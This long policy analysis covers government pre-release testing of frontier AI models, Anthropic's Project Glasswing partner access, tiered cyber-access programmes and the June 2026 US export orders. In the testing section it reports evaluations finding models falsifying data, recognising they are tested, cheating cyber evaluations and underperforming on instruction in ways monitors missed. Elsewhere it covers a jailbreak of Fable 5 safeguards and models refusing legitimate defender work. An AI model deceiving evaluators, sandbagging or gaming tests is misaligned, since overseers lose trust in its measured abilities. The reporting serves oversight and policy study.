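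The more important finding was that two companies had reached this level separately. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported AISI's explanation that such abilities are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. If that's right, restricting one dangerous model delays the danger only until the next company improves its ordinary product. A government that learns this before release can start preparing earlier.

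By the end of 2026 AISI had to build a harder range. It consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that defends against cyberattacks, and modelled the new range, Zero Energy, on the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included for comparison, failed every time. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

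Those prices come from a test that differed from a real attack in more than its disabled safeguards. The network was smaller than a typical company's, and no security team was watching for intruders. An early configuration error also gave the models access to internal resources that AISI had meant to keep out of reach, although neither obtained login credentials that way. The cost would be a good deal higher for a criminal who first had to get past the safeguards, but close to these figures for anyone who held a copy of a model without them.

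For that reason it matters who else sees the results. In Britain, findings feed into "day-to-day engagement" with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. Adam Beaumont, AISI's director at the end of 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. All of this is public, and an institute that tests models for national security dangers would be of little use if it kept its findings from the people responsible for national security.

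The American route is more direct because security agencies can take part in the testing itself. Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. When the taskforce started in November 2024, its members included the Defense Department, the NSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. An NSA employee may therefore see what an unreleased model does with its safeguards removed, under an agreement that its developer signed with a civilian standards agency.

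Test scores are fairly harmless to pass on, but working attacks are not, and private testers have already found some while evaluating unreleased models. The security company Irregular, testing GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. OpenAI reported that Irregular was disclosing them responsibly, which normally means telling the software's maker first. NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements includes no rule requiring government evaluators to do the same. The agreements or classified guidance may contain one, but companies whose software appears in these tests would have good reason to want to see it.

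### How much a short test proves

Critics of this system argue that testing a model for a few days, on terms the developer accepts, produces weak evidence. Much of the support for this view comes from the testers themselves.

Apollo Research ran Astra through simulated situations that invite deception. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given this awareness and the short time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

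Extra time would not fully solve that problem, but it does matter for tests of ability. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts had the model work on a hardened browser and let it use up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours it broke into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. The targets and conditions differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but someone who read only Irregular's result would have underestimated the model. AISI has also published findings that the measured ability of agents in its own tests rose when it raised the limit on how much computing they could use.

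Small tests can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI used Astra to replay 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and flagged 34 serious cases, about 0.06%, in which the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. At the same rate, a tester with 500 runs would have a nearly three in four chance of seeing no serious cases. An outside institute could honestly report that it had found nothing, even though the behaviour would still occur regularly across millions of users.

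Other problems are harder to fix with either time or numbers. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score does not always show the skill being tested. Scores can also be too low. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform on tests in ways that its monitors missed. Nobody has shown Astra doing this without being told to in AISI's or CAISI's tests, but a low score from such a model is now less reassuring.

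Test results also depend on which version of a model the institute receives. AISI scored a newer version of Mythos Preview higher than the one it had first reported on, and warned that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best systems can do. A developer acting in good faith may hand over an early version, keep training, and release something stronger than what the institute tested.

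The published record is also selective, because developers decide whether to submit a model. Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 shows that even a regular participant can choose not to submit one. The record therefore covers only models that companies were willing to have tested. This is a more serious limit than the number of days, because better methods cannot make up for a model AISI never receives.

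The institutes have a reasonable answer to some of this. They do not present their tests as certificates of safety. AISI stated in Astra's system card that it had tested only a narrow range of bad behaviour, in simulations, and might have missed other kinds. It defends permissive testing on the grounds that turning safeguards off shows what a model could do in the wrong hands, which governments need to know for planning. CAISI's agreements also provide for testing after release, and AISI tested Mythos Preview again when a newer version was available. To work with limited time and computing power, AISI has built tools including one that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and spends the effort where uncertainty remains.

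That answer works much better for failures than for passes. If a tester gets a model to deceive software developers in 60 runs, the model can clearly do it, however short the access was, and the company that built it has something specific to fix. But a model is more likely to pass when the test is short, when it recognises that it is being tested, or when the testers lack access to one of its versions. A government or customer should therefore give a published failure much more weight than a published pass.

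Giving testers longer and fuller access to a model also creates more chances for a leak, tampering or theft of the weights, and AISI's summer incident showed that testing can cause harm outside the laboratory. On 1 October AISI described security changes it had made to its evaluations since the incident and the work that remained. An institute that wants companies to hand over their strongest models for a month, with the safeguards off, has to convince them that its systems are as secure as theirs.

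## Anthropic's choice of partners for Claude Mythos

Anthropic itself chose the first companies to receive Claude Mythos Preview, and gave them the model to find and repair flaws in software rather than to measure it, as government testers do. On 7 April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it named eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

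Partners could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs without their source code, secure devices such as laptops, and test systems by attacking them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. They could use the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the launch partners were also selling access.

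Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits had a face value 25 times as large, but they probably cost Anthropic much less than that because they pay for its own service.

The case for urgency rested on flaws the model had already found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

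### How the places were given out

Anthropic explained its choice but published no criteria that an outsider could apply. It said the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target. If Microsoft repairs Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits without using the model. This is a good reason to start with a few large suppliers, but it doesn't explain why one bank or security company got a place and its competitor didn't.

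Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme. Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). ABI Research's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* notes that governments were largely left out as well.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

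This time Anthropic came closer to stating a standard. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements first. A threshold like 100 million people favours suppliers over the organisations they supply. A water company serving one city would fall far below it, but the firm that makes its control software might qualify.

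### Ten thousand flaws and a few hundred repairs

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model.

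Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000, because the partners examined private code and graded many of their own findings. The open-source figures are more reliable, since Anthropic paid six independent security firms to review those flaws. By 22 May the model had reported 6,202 open-source flaws that it rated high or critical. The reviewers, with some help from Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of them. They found 1,587 (about nine in ten) to be real, and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them, or nearly so. The model had therefore overrated roughly a third of the real flaws.

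Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* said that 14% of the 10,000 flaws had been repaired, but the 14% refers to the 75 fixed out of 530. The share of flaws that partners have fixed in their own products isn't public.

In May, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to maintainers, of which 97 (about 6%) had been repaired. By 2 November, Anthropic's public tally listed 5,087 reported flaws across 680 projects, of which 629 (about 12%) had been repaired. Over the same period, the number of reported but unrepaired flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. These totals include findings by other Claude models, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms.

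In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the veteran security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move but denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the details.

His complaint about repairs holds up well. Anthropic had some excuse in May, when most reports were only weeks old, but that excuse is weaker in November. Anthropic has a partial answer on secrecy. It can't describe an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, so it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can use the hash to check that the report hasn't changed. Outsiders can therefore verify claims only after a delay.

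The evidence goes against Schneier on whether Mythos was better in April and May. Mythos came out ahead in AISI's two attack simulations and in Mozilla's results, though Mozilla may also have put more effort into the later search. But Mythos's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a matter of degree.

### The race against the next model

Giving defenders the model first works only if they finish their repairs before attackers get one as good. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic described Glasswing as giving defenders a "window of time" before that happens.

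The window can stay open after a similar model is released publicly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June, nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing. Only a week before the release, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards for such a release. Fable 5 blocked many cybersecurity requests and passed them to a weaker model. If the blocks work, attackers gain little. The window closes when someone gets around the blocks, steals a restricted model, or publishes an equally capable one without safeguards.

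In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI's measurements suggest this could happen sooner. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the 4 to 7 months AISI found for earlier models, one would have matched it between August and November 2026.

A hypothetical software flaw illustrates the value of a head start. Suppose attackers get a comparable model on 1 December 2026, the software's maker needs one month to write a fix, a careful bank installs it within a week, and a hospital takes a year. With no head start, everyone finds the flaw on 1 December and the fix comes out on 1 January. The bank is exposed for just over five weeks and the hospital for 13 months.

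Now suppose a Glasswing partner finds the same flaw on 1 April and the correction comes out on 1 May. The bank is safe long before December. The hospital installs the correction the following May, so it is exposed for five months instead of 13.

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the versions of a program from before and after its correction, and AI makes this faster. If attackers learn everything from the correction on the day it comes out, the bank is exposed for one week and the hospital for 12 months, starting in May 2026. In that case, the head start shortens the hospital's exposure by only one month and makes it start seven months earlier.

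Real cases fall between these two, because attackers ignore many corrections. Still, the benefit goes mostly to organisations that update quickly, and nobody benefits from the discovery of flaws that maintainers haven't corrected, except by taking general precautions. Anthropic has accepted much of this. It said in May that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck, and in June that it would steadily move its support towards those later steps. Finding more flaws at the same rate of repair mainly produces a longer list of unrepaired ones, which would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

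The argument also assumes that only the chosen partners have the model. The Next Web summarised a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private internet forum had got into Mythos in April without Anthropic's permission. When Anthropic admitted the 150 new organisations in June, it still hadn't publicly explained how the group got in. The incident isn't evidence that attackers used the model, but each organisation Anthropic adds gives outsiders another way to reach it.

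### The firms left outside

People who complain about Glasswing's guest list have different problems, and access to the model would solve only some of them.

Small and mid-sized companies mostly use software that others write. Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Industry Is Having Five Conversations About Glasswing* argues on their behalf that they don't have the model, get no early notice when a partner repairs a flaw in software they also run, and take as long as ever to install updates. A 60-person manufacturer with Mythos Preview still couldn't repair Windows, so it would gain more from a warning and help installing the repair. Some help reaches such firms indirectly. SonicWall, whose security products protect many small businesses, joined Glasswing to test those products, and its customers benefit if it finds flaws before attackers do.

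Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, are short of time. Even before Mythos they were getting many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design corrections fast enough. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that figure leaves out the hardest cases if it covers only flaws already patched. In August Anthropic created a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers. The fund pays in Claude credits, which volunteers can use to draft corrections but not to cover the wages they would lose by taking a week off work to check them.

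Rival security companies have the strongest complaint, because a company that gets the model first can find flaws that its competitors miss, and can tell customers so. When Fortune revealed in March that Mythos existed, shares in seven security companies fell by between 5% and 11%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners about two weeks later. The other five, including Zscaler and SentinelOne, weren't among the named partners.

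ABI Research thought it practical to start with the largest companies but warned that doing so would entrench their advantage. Simulint's *Would Palo Alto Exist in a Glasswing World?* asked whether a young company could still grow into a big one if established companies always got the best model first, though Simulint has a stake in the answer. Forrester's *Project Glasswing* described even the established companies as dependent, since many of them could hardly do without Anthropic as a supplier, at least until another developer caught up.

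Anthropic also has a conflict of interest that the defensive argument doesn't address. It sells its own security product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests corrections. Claude Security was already running on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 21 August, when Anthropic said partners' products would get the model "soon". So Anthropic decides which security companies may build on its best model while competing with some of them.

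Anthropic has replied to all three groups that the restriction is temporary and that it is widening access as fast as it safely can. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It has given its scanning tools to qualifying security teams on request and pointed out that public models can already find large numbers of flaws. In September, 21 weeks after the launch partners' head start became public, it began letting ordinary users of Fable 5.1 search for flaws, though not build attacks from them.

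Claude Security, which gives customers Mythos's results without access to the model, is perhaps the most useful of these answers. Anthropic argues that most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model directly. Claude Security customers see a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask Mythos for a working attack. A dishonest customer could still submit open-source code that other people run to learn its flaws, so Anthropic needs to do some checking of customers too. But the product lets a mid-sized company benefit from Mythos without Anthropic having to trust it with direct access.

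### From invitation to application

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the more ordinary Cyber Verification Program, which gave approved security professionals versions of its public models that refused fewer requests. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported that a model blocked legitimate work in the morning and that Anthropic approved the application to the program the same afternoon. For months, the program did not include Mythos. The government's June directive interrupted access altogether, and in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, as it explained in *Made with Fable 5.1*.

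On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants through an expanded programme with three tiers, and Mythos 5.2 followed. Life scientists apply through a separate programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The price has also fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing partners were due to pay once their credits ran out.

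The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and it allows them to develop working attacks. They must show evidence of competence, run background checks on staff and strictly control accounts, and can have up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and payments between banks. It allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

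These rules, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, partly address Simulint's concern. A small testing company can qualify for Red Team Access if a public vulnerability record credits it with a recent discovery. Without that or similar proof, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provide an example of its work. A capable start-up can meet these requirements and can see them in advance, which nobody could do in April.

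Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security company needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers, and it can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model. Rejected applicants may reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

Anthropic also said that existing Glasswing members, including its April partners, would move into Specialized Access. New applicants to that tier must show that they are authorised to test critical systems, and must list what they can't do in the tier below.

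### OpenAI's version

OpenAI adopted similar rules after starting with a more open approach. Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for vetting security workers, accepted applications early on. After criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline that AppSec Santa quoted, OpenAI restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April. On 11 May it launched Daybreak, a set of security products and access rules. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners, so some of Anthropic's first partners were now partners of both companies. The list also includes Zscaler, which wasn't among Anthropic's named partners.

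In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue for general defence and Red for specialised attack research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models carried out requests for advanced attack techniques in its tests. The public GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time. Blue access removed the separate filters around that model, but the model itself still refused, and the figure rose only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offered only through Red, carried out 95.0% of the requests.

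That gap explains much of the frustration among approved users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models. A person can pass every identity check for the lower tier and still have the model refuse the work.

By late November the two companies' schemes looked like this:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work | Newest model with relaxed safeguards |
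|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Confirming flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and the tools for them | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
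| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

The last column shows the main difference. Independent researchers approved by Anthropic get its strongest model, with limits on the kind of work they can do. Those approved by OpenAI for Blue get relaxed safeguards only on weaker models, and on the newest Astra they have the same safeguards as any other customer. OpenAI's approach is safer if vetting individuals is unreliable, but Anthropic's is better for the freelance researchers who find and report many flaws in other people's software.

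Under OpenAI's terms, buying its products doesn't guarantee a place. Like Anthropic, it bars approved users from passing access on to customers, with an exception for vetted partners. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names large consultancies and security companies among those partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Fortinet. They may use the models on a customer's behalf, but the customer doesn't get access to them. A small business that wants this protection therefore has to buy it from one of these partners.

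OpenAI has committed more than Anthropic to organisations that update slowly. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, first for American water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers. By then it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. As with Anthropic's credits, much of the $1 billion is OpenAI's own service valued at its own prices, but the training and hands-on help address the step where repairs most often stall. OpenAI wants recipients to use it all within six months of the September announcement, by early March 2027. That is three months into the period when Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos.

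## The June 2026 orders on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. For part of June 2026, the US government decided who could use the model's successors, first by barring all foreign nationals and then by approving organisations by name. That month, the government also persuaded OpenAI to launch its newest model to only a few customers. The table shows who outside the companies could use each model.

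| From | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Some Project Glasswing partners | Nobody |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations | About 20 customers |
| 1 July | Anyone | The approved US organisations | Customers in the limited preview |

### Three days on sale

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to some Glasswing partners. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

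The US government had helped test Fable 5 before its public release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

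On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, according to Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026). The government instead imposed a licensing requirement. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, telling it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, anywhere in the world. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He didn't explain why the order was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report.

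The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. An internet address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and Anthropic may not know who is behind them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that they might have to police this indirect use too. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported.

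### The dispute over the jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government acted after learning of the researchers' report.

Officials attributed the decision partly to Anthropic's behaviour. A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

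Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave a more technical reason in July. Members of a House committee asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. His answer fits a little awkwardly with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

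Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave nobody a new capability. The company found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said that it deliberately sets its filters to block some harmless requests, so that getting slightly past them doesn't give a user anything dangerous. It said Amazon's technique fell within this safety margin.

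These are Anthropic's own tests, and its first statement, on the night of the order, mentioned only minor, already known flaws, not the exploit code. But outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and specialists, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to O'Brien.

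A better argument for the government than the one about recklessness is that the two products share a model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders. A small flaw in them might have been the first sign of a larger one, and on 12 June officials could not be sure whether it was. That might justify a short pause for testing, but it doesn't explain why the rule was about nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same trick, or why weaker models that could produce the same results stayed on sale.

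### Two lists on one day

On 24 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government wanted a limited launch for GPT-5.6. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Stan described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

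Two days later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 unnamed customers. Altman's remark and O'Brien's report both indicate that officials approved the customer list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses milder wording. It describes trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only saw the list.

No law required OpenAI to agree, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not cover OpenAI's models. But OpenAI had just seen that letter force its main rival to withdraw its best products within hours, so refusing would have been risky.

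OpenAI complied, but said in the same announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits as a short-term step towards a general release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI also judged the model to be below the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. By August the public could use the model.

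Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on the same Friday, 26 June. He allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The permission also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported.

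Fable 5 stayed blocked, which was odd because the complaint had been about Fable's safeguards, yet the government first allowed access to the version with fewer of them. Officials probably trusted the people on the list more than they trusted any filter. For four days, a large company on the list could use the more dangerous product, while a small firm that was not on it could not use the safer one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

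### The terms of the return

On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more of users' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

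Anthropic also promised the government that it would give chosen agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic was already doing some of this. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, made cooperation before release voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated these promises under a licence requirement. In July, according to S&P Global, Kessler said companies now understood that his office had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignored the order's pathway.

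The most useful product of the negotiations may be a draft scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four measures:

- how far the trick takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique scores low on the first measure. It might score higher on the last, because Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A shared scale would not have settled the June dispute, but officials would have had to say which of these measures worried them.

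Anthropic did not have full control over who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, only the approved American organisations had regained access, and the company was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, including those abroad.

### How a chat can become an export

Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or knowledge abroad. The main American statute for dual-use technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through its Export Administration Regulations. BIS can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for something the company could previously export without one.

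Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, since it applied to every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the first provision an odd choice because it concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Britons, and identified no military-intelligence use.

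The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the code hasn't left the country.

It is much less clear that using a model over the internet counts as a deemed export, which requires the "release" of technology or source code. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Harvard essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat as a release. Anthropic's foreign staff who work directly with the weights are a different case, since that access probably is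 a release.

Commerce could answer that access lets rivals copy the model through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it would have trouble denying the danger. The Harvard essay counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat a release. The comparison is good, but it gets weaker if distillation turns out to be cheap and common.

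The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He has also raised the possibility that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That theory avoids the argument over release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's order concerned the models themselves, and he named no controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

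On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps in the law on emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for the kind of letter Commerce had sent.

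No court is known to have ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Judges usually won't decide a dispute about an order that is no longer in force, though they can make an exception when the government may well do the same thing again. Kessler's remark about BIS's tools would help a plaintiff argue for that exception.

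Anthropic did not join the case. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and probably had more to gain from a quick settlement than from a precedent.

### What the shutdown cost

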